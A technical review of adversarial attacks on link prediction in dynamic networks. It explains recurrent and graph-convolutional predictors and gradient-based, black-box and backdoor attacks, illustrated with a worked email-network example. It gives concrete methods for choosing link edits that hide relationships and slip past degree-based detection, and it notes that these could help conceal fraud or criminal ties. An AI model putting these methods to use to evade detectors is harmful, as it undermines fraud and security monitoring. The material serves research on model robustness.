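# Adversarial attacks on link prediction in dynamic networks with recurrent and graph-convolutional models

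## Predicting links in a changing network, and what an attacker wants

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and links between pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the links are friendships; in a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the links are transfers. Link prediction uses the recorded links to estimate which other pairs of nodes have an unrecorded link or will form one later. *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists online recommendation, research on contagion and the study of organisations among the uses of link prediction.

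Most real networks are dynamic, meaning that links between their nodes appear and disappear over time. A link predictor that takes the order of these changes into account can learn patterns that a single snapshot hides. Since 2019, researchers have shown that deliberately adding or deleting a few past links, a form of adversarial attack, can make such predictors fail.

Researchers usually store a dynamic network as a series of snapshots, each containing the links present during one time interval. With n nodes, the snapshot for interval t is an n-by-n adjacency matrix A_t. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if nodes i and j had a link during that interval, and 0 otherwise. Some researchers instead keep a timed-edge stream, a list of links with individual time stamps.

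Take five colleagues, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, and let a link mean that two of them emailed each other at least once in a given week. In week 1 the linked pairs are Ana–Ben, Ben–Dev, Chloe–Eva and Dev–Eva. In week 2 Dev and Eva stop writing and Ana and Dev start. In week 3 Ben and Dev stop, and Chloe and Dev start. With rows and columns in alphabetical order, the three snapshots are:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\\0&1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\\1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad A_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&1\\1&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

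The matrices are symmetric because email links have no direction here, so each link appears as two ones. A one means the pair exchanged at least one message that week, so deleting a link from a snapshot means removing all of their messages from that week.

*Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines the prediction task as learning a mapping from the last N snapshots, S = {A_{t−N}, …, A_{t−1}}, to the next one, A_t. The set of nodes stays fixed. The models use recurrent networks and graph convolution to output a probability for every pair of nodes, and a pair counts as a predicted link if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in the work of Fan and colleagues. In the example, N is 3 and the model must predict week 4. Suppose it returns the probabilities in the third column below. The target link is the future link whose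 prediction an attacker wants to change, here Ana–Dev.

| Pair | Link in week 4? | Probability, clean history | Probability, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ana–Dev (target) | yes | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Chloe–Dev | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chloe–Eva | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ben–Dev | no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dev–Eva | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ana–Chloe | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ana–Eva | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |
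| Ben–Chloe | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ben–Eva | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column supposes two edits, where an edit means adding or deleting one link in one snapshot. The attacker deletes Ana–Dev from week 3 and adds Ana–Eva to the same week. (A real pair of edits would shift the other nine probabilities a little too. Holding them still keeps the arithmetic short.)

### Why someone would tamper with a predictor

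Ana and Dev may simply be a couple who don't want their employer to know. Link prediction can expose people like them, because whoever runs it can infer relationships that nobody declared. Staying off a platform doesn't guarantee privacy either. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012) showed that a social network's operator can predict, with a high rate of success, whether two non-members know each other.

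In *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018) asked how people who want to stay hidden could change the links around them. In one test, a single user of a phone network with 248,763 users and 829,725 calls tried to hide one relationship with ten edits. Removing well-chosen links worked, while adding links did much less and had no effect by one of the two measures. The study used fixed networks and simple predictors that score a pair mostly by its common neighbours, but the motive is the same in changing networks.

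*Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (Zhou, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) describes how the same link deletions can help ordinary people protect their privacy and help members of a gang or a terrorist network avoid arrest. Chen and colleagues begin their paper with protecting intimate relationships and end it with Ethereum, a public blockchain, where a user who wants to make a future transaction discreetly could first send transfers to addresses that the attack selects. The same edits could protect privacy or conceal a crime, depending on the transaction.

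*Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (Budi and Amagasa, 2026) describes several motives for attacks. Malicious users may create or remove connections to manipulate a recommender system, fraudsters may alter their transaction patterns to evade a detector, and others may attack a predictor to find its weaknesses before it is used. The last motive probably fits the published research best, since many of the attacks need access that only the model's owner is likely to have.

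### When the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by when the attacker intervenes. An evasion attack changes the input of a model that is already trained. If the employer trained its predictor last year and Ana tampers with weeks 1 to 3, that is evasion. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so that the trained model is wrong. In dynamic networks, the same edit can be both, because an employer who retrains every month will first feed Ana's edited weeks to the predictor as input and later train on them.

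A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants a chosen pattern, the trigger, in the training data so that the model makes errors only when the trigger appears in its input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training and test data. In *Dyn-Backdoor* (2021), the trigger is a short sequence of small subgraphs, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against several dynamic link predictors.

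Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given input entry changed slightly. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not see the parameters. Fan and colleagues assume the attacker can still query the model and see its predictions. *LoReTTA* (2025), a poisoning attack on timed-edge streams, describes a "strict black-box setting" in which the attacker does not know the architecture, the loss function or the gradients, but can see the training data. NIST lists access to data distributed like the training data among its "gray-box" assumptions, so by that standard *LoReTTA* is not quite black-box.

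Attackers also differ in their goals. Ana cares about one link, while someone who wants to ruin a recommender cares about overall accuracy. Fan and colleagues, *LoReTTA* and *Spear and Shield* (2023) all study attackers with the broader goal.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Chen and colleagues write the attack on a target link as a minimisation. With the limit on edits spelled out, it reads:

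$$\min_{\hat S}\; P\big(A_t(i,j)=1 \,\big|\, \hat S\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat S-S|\le b$$

Here S is the true history, Ŝ is the edited one, |Ŝ − S| is the number of edits, and b is the perturbation budget, the most edits the attacker may make. In the example, i is Ana, j is Dev, t is week 4, and b is 2. The attacker looks for the edited history under which the model gives the Ana–Dev link the lowest probability.

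Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) state the problem more generally in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*. Their attacker maximises the model's prediction error on a chosen set of node pairs, under any chosen constraint. This also covers the reverse goal of making the model predict a link that will never appear. To attack overall accuracy, Fan and colleagues maximise the number of entries in which the predicted matrix differs from the true one.

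An attacker with access to the model could solve the example by brute force, since ten pairs over three weeks allow only 30 single edits and 435 combinations of two. But a network of 2,000 nodes with ten snapshots allows about 20 million single edits and some 200 trillion combinations of two. An efficient exact method is also unlikely in general. Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the best edits is NP-complete even for a fixed network and nine simple similarity scores, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

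Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts, following gradients when they are available and learning by trial and error when they are not. White-box tests suggest how much damage attackers with less knowledge can hope to do. Budi and Amagasa say these tests establish upper bounds on a model's vulnerability, but a better search with the same knowledge might do more damage, so a test shows only that a model can withstand the particular search it used.

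The budget can take several forms, which permit different attacks. Budi and Amagasa fix a total number of edits. *Spear and Shield*, whose attacker only adds links, sets the total as a share of all links. The example has 12 links over the three weeks, so a 25% share allows three edits, in any week. Fan and colleagues cap each snapshot separately. Each week has four links, so the same 25% allows one edit per week. Sharma and colleagues object that a fixed total lets an attacker put every edit into one snapshot, producing a spike that a monitoring system would notice. Their change-based budget limits the edits at each step to a fraction ε of the number of links that changed since the previous snapshot. Two links changed between weeks 2 and 3, so an ε of 0.5 allows one edit in week 3. Ana's two edits, both in week 3, fit a fixed total of two but exceed both per-week limits.

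### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is a poor measure of link prediction because nearly all pairs of nodes have no link. One of the networks that Fan and colleagues use, a record of which voles were caught in the same traps, has about 1,500 nodes and 4,600 links in total, out of more than 1.1 million possible pairs. A model that predicted no links would be right more than 99% of the time, so researchers use other scores.

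Attack success rate is the share of correctly predicted target links that the attack hides. At the 0.5 threshold, the model in the example correctly predicts Ana–Ben, Ana–Dev and Chloe–Dev. It misses Dev–Eva, so that link does not count. Suppose the attacker attacks each of these three links separately with a budget of three edits, hides Ana–Dev with two and Chloe–Dev with one, and fails to hide Ana–Ben. The success rate is then 2/3, or 67%.

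Chen and colleagues pair it with the average number of edits per target link, counting a failed attack as the full budget. Here that gives (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2. The average therefore depends on the budget the researchers chose, because even a link that no number of edits could hide counts as three.

Precision is the fraction of predicted links that are real, and recall is the fraction of real links that the model predicted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On the clean history, the model predicts four links, three of them real, and week 4 has four real links, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. After the attack on Ana–Dev, it predicts three links, two of them real, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 falls to 0.57.

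ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold. Waniek and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Week 4 has four linked pairs and six unlinked ones, which makes 24 comparisons. Before the attack, the linked pair scores higher in all but two of them, because Dev–Eva scores below Chloe–Eva and Ben–Dev, so the ROC-AUC is 22/24 = 0.92. After the attack, Ana–Dev also scores below those two pairs, and the ROC-AUC falls to 20/24 = 0.83.

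Relative drop is the fall in a score as a percentage of its value before the attack. In the example, it is (22 − 20)/22, or about 9%, for ROC-AUC and (0.75 − 0.57)/0.75, or about 24%, for F1. The two edits that caused these modest drops fully achieved Ana's goal, so an attack on one particular link can succeed even when the relative drop across the whole network is small.

A large drop in ROC-AUC can mean that an attack has made the model worse than guessing. For a model that starts at 0.95, falling to 0.5, the level of guessing, is a 47% drop. Any larger drop means that the model now ranks pairs without links above pairs with them more often than not. Sharma and colleagues report drops close to 100% in some of their tests. They attack 100 real links and 100 absent ones, one at a time, so the attacker can push the real links down and the absent ones up until the ranking is almost exactly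 reversed.

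## Predictors built from recurrence and graph convolution, 2018 to 2020

An edit to an old snapshot can change a prediction only if the model carries the edit's effect through to the final score. Predictors published between 2018 and 2020 do this in very different ways, and a version of one of them doesn't do it at all. Most combine a recurrent layer, which processes the snapshots in order and passes a numerical summary from each one to the next, with a graph-convolution layer, which combines each node's data with that of its neighbours.

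### What a recurrent layer computes

A recurrent layer keeps its summary in a vector called the hidden state, h, and updates it at every step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) controls the update with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Pareja, Domeniconi and colleagues (2019), in *EvolveGCN*, write it as follows, here for a single input vector x_t:

$$\begin{aligned}r_t&=\mathrm{sigmoid}(b_r+U_r h_{t-1}+W_r x_t)\\ z_t&=\mathrm{sigmoid}(b_z+U_z h_{t-1}+W_z x_t)\\ \tilde h_t&=\tanh\big(b_h+U_h(h_{t-1}\circ r_t)+W_h x_t\big)\\ h_t&=z_t\circ\tilde h_t+(1-z_t)\circ h_{t-1}\end{aligned}$$

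The input x_t could be one node's row of the adjacency matrix. Training sets the values of W, U and b. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate r_t controls how much of the old state goes into h̃_t, a candidate for the new state. The update gate z_t then mixes the old state with the candidate. If z_t is 0.1, the new state is 90% old state and 10% candidate.

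Suppose the update gate stays at 0.1 and an edit changes the state at the first of ten snapshots. Nine updates follow, so the part of the change that passes straight from state to state shrinks to 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its original size. With the gate at 0.5, it shrinks to 0.2%. The change also passes through the gates and the candidate, which can weaken or amplify it. How long an early edit affects the state therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

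Long short-term memory (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state c. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *E-LSTM-D*, describe three gates, each a sigmoid of the current input and the previous hidden state, which act as follows:

$$c_t=f_t\circ c_{t-1}+i_t\circ\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\circ\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate c̃_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result goes into the hidden state. A GRU can add new content only by discarding an equal share of the old. An LSTM can keep its forget gate near 1 while adding new content, so an early change can stay in the cell state at almost full size.

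### What a graph-convolution layer computes

A graph-convolution layer takes a matrix H with one row of numbers per node and returns a new one:

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\hat A\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

Here l is the layer number, W holds the trained weights, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds each node's number of links, including the one to itself. For linked nodes i and j, the entry of Â is 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are the nodes' link counts in D̃.

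In week 3 of the email example, Ana has links to Ben and Dev, so Ana's number is 3. Ben's is 2 and Dev's is 3. Before the multiplication by W, Ana's new row is therefore 0.33 times Ana's old row, plus 0.41 times Ben's, plus 0.33 times Dev's. If Ana deletes the link to Dev, Ana's new row becomes half Ana's old row and half Ben's. The deletion also changes Ben's and Chloe's new rows. Ana and Dev each have one link fewer, which gives Ana's row more weight in Ben's and Dev's row more weight in Chloe's. Only Eva's row stays the same, and a second layer would change it too, because Eva has a link to Chloe. L layers can spread an edit to every node within L links of its two endpoints.

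### Two predictors without graph convolution

The five main predictors of the period put these parts together differently:

| Model | How it processes a snapshot | What it carries forward | What the final scoring step receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDNE | GRUs, on one node's links at a time | the node's hidden states | the hidden states from every snapshot |
| E-LSTM-D | fully connected encoder | LSTM states | the final LSTM output |
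| GC-LSTM | LSTM with convolution inside it | LSTM states, mixed between neighbours | the final hidden state |
| DyGCN | graph convolution | LSTM states | the final LSTM output |
| EvolveGCN | graph convolution | the convolution's own weights | node vectors from the last snapshot |

DDNE comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dynamic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*. Chen and colleagues, who chose it as the target of the first attack, set out its equations. To predict Ana's links, the model takes Ana's row from each snapshot, which for week 3 is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). One GRU processes these rows from oldest to newest and another from newest to oldest. The model then joins all the hidden states into one long vector:

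$$c_i=[h_i^{t-N},\dots,h_i^{t-1}],\qquad h_i^k=[\overrightarrow{h}_i^k,\overleftarrow{h}_i^k]$$

A decoder turns c_i into one probability for each possible partner of node i. It consists of fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

With three weeks of history, c_i contains six hidden states, three from each direction. An edit to Ana's row in week 1 changes all three forward GRU states and one backward state. An edit in week 3 changes one forward state and all three backward states. With N snapshots, an edit to any one of them changes N + 1 of the 2N states. The decoder receives all of these states directly, so an early edit can affect the prediction without passing through a long chain of updates. If a trained DDNE gives more weight to recent snapshots, it learned that weighting from the data.

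The equations also limit where an attacker can usefully make edits. Only Ana's rows enter the calculation of Ana's probabilities, so once the model is trained, no edit between two other people can change them. DDNE scores Ana–Dev twice, once from Ana's history and once from Dev's. Adding a link between Ana and Eva can lower the first score but doesn't affect the second. This matters little in a directed network, which is the kind Chen and colleagues define, because the two scores refer to different links. In an undirected network, an operator could compare the two scores.

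E-LSTM-D replaces DDNE's joined states with a single final state. An encoder of fully connected layers compresses each snapshot, a stack of LSTM cells processes the compressed snapshots in order, and a decoder expands only the LSTM's features for the predicted snapshot into a full matrix of probabilities. To affect the prediction, an edit in the first of ten snapshots therefore has to pass through the encoder and persist in the LSTM's states through nine more steps. The *E-LSTM-D* paper presents the model as a way to predict both new and disappearing links, and criticises most earlier methods for handling only new ones.

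### Convolution inside the LSTM, or before it

In *GC-LSTM*, Chen, Wang and Xu (2018) put the graph convolution inside the LSTM. The forget gate and the cell state become

$$\begin{aligned}f_t&=\sigma\big(A_tW_f+\mathrm{GCN}^K_f(\tilde A_{t-1},h_{t-1})+b_f\big)\\ c_t&=f_t\circ \mathrm{GCN}^K_c(c_{t-1})+i_t\circ\tilde c_t\end{aligned}$$

and the other gates change in the same way. GCN^K is a version of graph convolution that draws on all nodes up to K links away, and the model uses K = 3. In an ordinary LSTM that processes each node separately, Ana's state depends on Ana's previous state and new input. In GC-LSTM it also depends on the previous states of everyone within three links of Ana.

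An early edit's effect can therefore spread to more nodes even as it fades. The edit enters through A_t, and the convolution carries its effect three links away at the next step, six at the step after, and so on. The edited snapshot also determines which nodes the next step mixes together, so a link between two people whom Ana has never written to can change her predicted links. This cannot happen in a trained DDNE. The decoder receives only the last hidden state, so an early edit affects the prediction only if its effect lasts through the later updates.

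Chen, Wang and Xu tested the model on six networks of emails, messages and face-to-face contacts, using ten snapshots to predict the next. On emails within a manufacturing company, its average ROC-AUC over 80 test snapshots was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for DDNE. On the Linux kernel mailing list it scored 0.90, slightly below DDNE's 0.91 and well below the 0.99 of TNE, an older method based on matrix factorisation.

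Before training, they removed links that did not reappear within eight intervals, reasoning that some contacts are only temporary. If an operator applied the same filter to incoming data, it would also discard many of the one-off links an attacker had added, so the attacker would have to repeat each of them. The filter would not protect against deleted links.

DyGCN applies the two components one after the other. Fan and colleagues, who chose it as the target of their black-box attack, use this name for a design by Manessi, Rozza and Manzo. Chen, Wang and Xu had noted that the original design could not predict links in a dynamic network. In the version that Fan and colleagues attack, a fully connected layer after the last LSTM output produces the matrix of predicted links:

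$$H_j^{(l+1)}=\sigma(\hat A_jH_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}),\qquad Y_j=\mathrm{LSTM}(H_j^{(L)}),\qquad Z_t=\sigma\big(\mathrm{fc}(Y_{t-1})\big)$$

Here j numbers the snapshots, and the LSTM also carries its states over from the previous one. The model has three convolution layers and a two-layer LSTM. Within the edited snapshot, convolution can spread an edit up to three links from its endpoints. After that, only the LSTM carries the edit's effect forward, whereas GC-LSTM mixes neighbours again at every step. The networks in these tests had no data about the nodes, so Fan and colleagues used the identity matrix as input, which only distinguishes the nodes from one another. Everything else the model learns about a node comes from the links, which the attacker can edit.

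### EvolveGCN and the edits that go nowhere

The models above carry forward information about particular nodes, which is awkward when accounts open and close. Pareja and colleagues designed EvolveGCN to avoid this. Its recurrent network updates the weights of the graph convolution instead, and the same weights apply to any node, including one that has just joined. The model comes in two versions:

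$$\text{H version: } W_t^{(l)}=\mathrm{GRU}\big(H_t^{(l)},W_{t-1}^{(l)}\big)\qquad\qquad \text{O version: } W_t^{(l)}=\mathrm{LSTM}\big(W_{t-1}^{(l)}\big)$$

Both then use the weights W_t in an ordinary graph convolution on snapshot t. To score a pair of nodes, the model joins their vectors from the latest snapshot and feeds the result to a small neural network.

In the H version, an early edit can reach the output through the weights, because it changes some rows of H_t and the GRU computes the next weights partly from those rows. But the GRU's input has to match the size of the weight matrix, so the model ranks the nodes with a trained scoring vector and passes on only the top k. An early edit therefore affects the weights only if it alters the row of a selected node or changes which nodes the model selects. Because the weights apply to every node, such an edit can shift predictions far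 from the two people whose link the attacker edited.

In the O version, the graph never enters the weight update. Once training ends, W_1, W_2, W_3 and so on are fixed matrices, the same whatever snapshots the model receives. For the two convolution layers that Pareja and colleagues use, the vectors behind the prediction, with T as the latest snapshot, are

$$H_T^{(2)}=\hat A_T\,\sigma\big(\hat A_T X_T W_T^{(0)}\big)W_T^{(1)}$$

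where X_T holds the input features of the nodes. No earlier snapshot appears in this formula. An edit to one of them leaves the output exactly as it was, and the gradient with respect to every entry of those snapshots is zero. In the email example, an attacker who tampers with weeks 1 and 2 of a trained O model achieves nothing. Ana's two edits could work, because both fall in week 3.

Pareja and colleagues describe the convolution's parameters as encoding the history. For the O version, this is true only of the history that the model saw in training. Common implementations match the equations. In the library Torch Spatiotemporal, the O version's LSTM cell receives only the weight matrix and its own state. The library PyTorch Geometric Temporal uses a GRU instead of the LSTM but also feeds it only the weights. In a third-party implementation, *models.py*, the node data in the O version's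 weight update is commented out, and the model returns the output for the last snapshot only. *Bottleneck Analysis of Dynamic Graph Neural Network Inference on CPU and GPU* (2022) describes the difference between the two versions in the same way.

An attacker can get around this in two ways. If the operator computes the node features from the whole history, for example by counting all of a person's past links, then an early edit changes X_T. When a network had no node features, Pareja and colleagues used each node's number of links. An attacker can also edit the data before training, since the starting weights and the LSTM's own parameters depend on the training snapshots.

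Budi and Amagasa found EvolveGCN-O more fragile than GC-LSTM in most of their tests, which they explain by saying that early edits accumulate influence as the weights evolve. When they describe the experiment, they correctly give the O version's formula, in which the weights depend only on earlier weights. But their explanation uses a different formula, in which the weights also depend on the node data, H_{t−1}. Under the correct formula, edits can't accumulate influence this way in a trained model. Edits made before training could still affect the learned parameters, and Budi and Amagasa say they made theirs then, but they also say that both models trained on clean snapshots. The fragility may well be real, but the paper doesn't establish its cause.

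Because of the missing route, a test that spreads 50 edits evenly over ten input snapshots wastes 45 of them on a trained O model. If the attack then fails, the reason may be that only five edits could affect the prediction. The O version is protected against tampering with old records because it ignores them when it predicts, but it also loses any useful information they contain.

The accuracy results suggest that this drawback matters more on some data than on others. Pareja and colleagues measured mean average precision, a ranking score that is 1 when every real link ranks above every absent one. On messages between students, the O version scored 0.027, and a graph convolution with no model of time scored 0.025. On a synthetic network, the two scored almost the same (0.1989 and 0.1987). On a network of internet routers, the O version scored 0.114 and the graph convolution scored 0.0003.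 A fixed schedule of changing weights can evidently help a great deal on some data, even when the model takes nothing from the earlier snapshots at prediction time.

### Counting existing links more heavily

Because so few pairs have a link, training can settle on predicting almost nothing. DDNE, E-LSTM-D and DyGCN counter this by making errors on existing links more expensive. In the form that Fan and colleagues use for DyGCN, the training error for one snapshot is

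$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\,\big(A_t(i,j)-P_t(i,j)\big)^2,\qquad b_{ij}=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } A_t(i,j)=1\\ 1 & \text{if } A_t(i,j)=0\end{cases}$$

where P_t(i,j) is the model's output and β is greater than 1. They set β to 10.

The weighting changes what the output means. Suppose that, given the history, a pair has a true chance q of forming a link. The output p that minimises the expected error βq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is

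$$p=\frac{\beta q}{\beta q+1-q}$$

Without weighting, β is 1 and p equals q. With β at 10, a pair with a 30% chance of a link gets an output of 0.81, and the output exceeds 0.5 whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. A model trained this way predicts many unlikely links, which raises recall and lowers precision.

This weighting also changes the attacker's task. To hide a link from an ideal model with β = 10, the edits have to make the link look less than 9% likely, compared with less than 50% for a model with equal weights. Inventing a false link becomes easier for the same reason. Real models only approximate this ideal, but attack success rates for models with different weights are not directly comparable, even at the same threshold of 0.5.

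The size of the effect depends on the details of how each model is trained. In the matrix form of its loss, E-LSTM-D multiplies the error by β before squaring it, so a β of 10 would act like a weight of 100. GC-LSTM has no such weight. Chen, Wang and Xu recognise that a plain squared error pushes predictions towards zero, and they add a penalty on large model weights. This may reduce overfitting, but it does not make existing links count for more. EvolveGCN trains on existing links and a random sample of absent ones, and keeping one absent pair in ten has the same average effect as weighting existing links by ten.

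DDNE's loss also includes a term that sums, over pairs of nodes i and j, the distance between c_i and c_j multiplied by the number of past links between the two nodes. It pulls together the vectors of nodes that were often linked, so an attacker who edits the training data can affect DDNE through this term as well as through the prediction error.

### The same group on both sides, and later designs

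Jinyin Chen is the first author of the E-LSTM-D and GC-LSTM papers and of the paper that introduced the first attack on a dynamic link predictor. Jian Zhang and Qi Xuan worked on E-LSTM-D and the attack. The group tested its attack on DDNE, which other researchers had built, and wrote that the choice of model doesn't matter as long as the model predicts reasonably well. The routes traced above give some reason to doubt this. DDNE supplies gradients for every snapshot, while a trained EvolveGCN-O supplies them only for the last, so the same search would have far fewer useful edits to choose from.

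Later designs often use attention, in which a model computes a score for each piece of its input and combines the pieces according to those scores. Budi and Amagasa give the examples of DySAT, which applies attention to a node's neighbours and its past snapshots, and TGAT, which applies it to streams of timed edges. Such streams need their own attacks. As in DDNE, attention over past snapshots gives every snapshot a direct path to the output, and the attention scores determine how much an early edit affects that output. Attacks are still commonly tested on the older designs, and Budi and Amagasa targeted EvolveGCN-O and GC-LSTM in 2026.

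## From attacks on a fixed graph to attacks on a sequence of graphs

Attacks on dynamic link predictors reuse methods developed for fixed graphs, mainly in 2018 and 2019. Most of these methods targeted node classification, which means predicting each node's category from its links, its own data and a few labelled examples. In a citation network, the category could be a paper's topic.

### Nettack and the degree test

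*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which edits links and node features to make a graph convolutional network misclassify one chosen node. The attacker might control only other nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks several accounts to change how a model classifies another account.

Nettack first trains a simplified two-layer network without the nonlinear function σ. The score of node v for class c is then an entry of Â²XW, where X holds the node data and W the trained weights. The attack tries to maximise

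$$\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the original class, c_old. Two layers reach only nodes within two links of the target, so Nettack can quickly recalculate this lead after any single edit. It tries every permitted edit, keeps the best one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. The operator's model then trains on the edited graph, which makes this a poisoning attack.

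Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget alone does not keep an attack hidden. In many real networks, the number of links per node roughly follows a power law, with many poorly connected nodes and a few very well connected ones. Nettack fits one power law to the original and edited graphs together, then a separate one to each, and compares the log-likelihoods l of the fits:

$$\Lambda=2\,l(\text{separate fits})-2\,l(\text{joint fit})$$

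A larger Λ means the two graphs look more different. Nettack allows an edit only if Λ stays below about 0.004. A conventional test at the 5% level detects a difference only when Λ exceeds 3.84, so Nettack's limit is nearly a thousand times lower.

Ana's two edits to week 3 would pass even this test. Dev loses a link and Eva gains one, but the network still has three people with two links and two people with one, so Λ is exactly zero.

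Nettack is still a standard reference point. For example, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses it as a representative attack on language models that work with graphs.

### Following the gradient

*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used gradients, although Zügner and colleagues considered them poorly suited to graphs because a link is either present or absent and cannot change slightly.

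The fast gradient attack trains a graph convolutional network and computes its loss L on the target node alone. It then differentiates this loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix:

$$g_{ij}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}},\qquad \hat g_{ij}=\frac{g_{ij}+g_{ji}}{2}$$

The second step averages the two entries for each undirected link. The attack then selects the pair with the largest absolute value of ĝ. If the value is positive, adding the link should increase the loss, and if it is negative, deleting the link should. The attack skips the pair if the link to add already exists or the link to delete doesn't. It recalculates the gradients after each edit. Nettack computes the exact effect of each edit on a simplified model, whereas the fast gradient attack estimates the effect on the full model.

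Chen and colleagues distinguish a direct attack, which edits only the target's own links, from an indirect one, which edits only links between other nodes. Ordinary users can usually edit only their own links, while a network's manager might prefer indirect edits because they are harder to trace to the target.

Later in 2018, Chen, Shi and colleagues, in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, applied the same rule to link prediction. Their iterative gradient attack targets a graph auto-encoder, which uses two graph-convolution layers to give each node a vector and scores a pair by the sigmoid of the two vectors' dot product. The attack loss covers only the target link:

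$$\tilde L=-w\,Y\ln p-(1-Y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of the link, Y is 1 if the link exists and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that compensates for the rarity of links.

Suppose the target is Ana–Dev and, in week 3, the gradient is +1.2 for Ana–Ben, −0.9 for Ana–Dev and +0.6 for Ana–Eva. Ana–Ben has the largest gradient in absolute value, but a positive gradient means adding a link, and Ana and Ben already have one. The attack therefore skips that pair and deletes Ana–Dev. It then recalculates the gradients. If Ana–Eva now has the largest usable gradient and it is still positive, the attack adds that link.

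Recalculating mattered a great deal. A version that calculated the gradient once and made all its edits together hid between 15% and 37% of target links from the auto-encoder. The iterative version hid between 53% and 70%:

| Network | Links | Average link degree | Hidden, any link editable | Hidden, one endpoint's links only | Average edits per target, any link editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
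| Co-authors in network science | 2,472 | 10 | 56% | 24% | 8 |
| Yeast proteins | 11,693 | 59 | 70% | 32% | 47 |
| Facebook friends | 88,234 | 190 | 53% | 23% | 135 |

Chen and colleagues set the edit budget for each target link to its link degree, the number of other links that its two endpoints have. They also wrote that edits are unnoticeable if they are far fewer than the link degree, a standard their own budget does not meet. On Facebook, 135 edits are only 0.15% of the network's links, but they could replace most of the friendships of the two people whose link is targeted. With three edits, the attack hid 68% of co-author links with a link degree of two or three, but no Facebook links and no yeast links with a link degree above 12.

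The edits also transferred to predictors that the attack had not used. They hid more than 95% of target links from four similarity scores, such as the number of common neighbours. But these scores were easy to attack. Even DICE, a simple heuristic that uses no gradients, hid at least 81% of the links from them by deleting links close to the target and adding distant ones.

### Allowing fractions of an edit

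Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, found another way to use gradients. They describe an attack by a vector s with one entry per pair of nodes, which is 1 if the attacker edits that pair and 0 otherwise. While searching, they let each entry take any value between 0 and 1. Projected gradient descent then repeats two steps:

$$a=s-\eta\,\nabla f(s),\qquad s\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(a-\mu)$$

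The first step moves s in the direction that reduces f, a loss that is lower when the model makes more errors, and η sets the step size. The second step brings s back within the budget b. The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If the clipped values add up to b or less, μ is zero. Otherwise, μ is the number that makes them add up to exactly b.

For three candidate edits with values 1.3, 0.7 and 0.4 and a budget of one edit, clipping alone gives 1, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 2.1. Subtracting μ = 0.5 first gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1. At the end, the attack treats these numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of whole edits, and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

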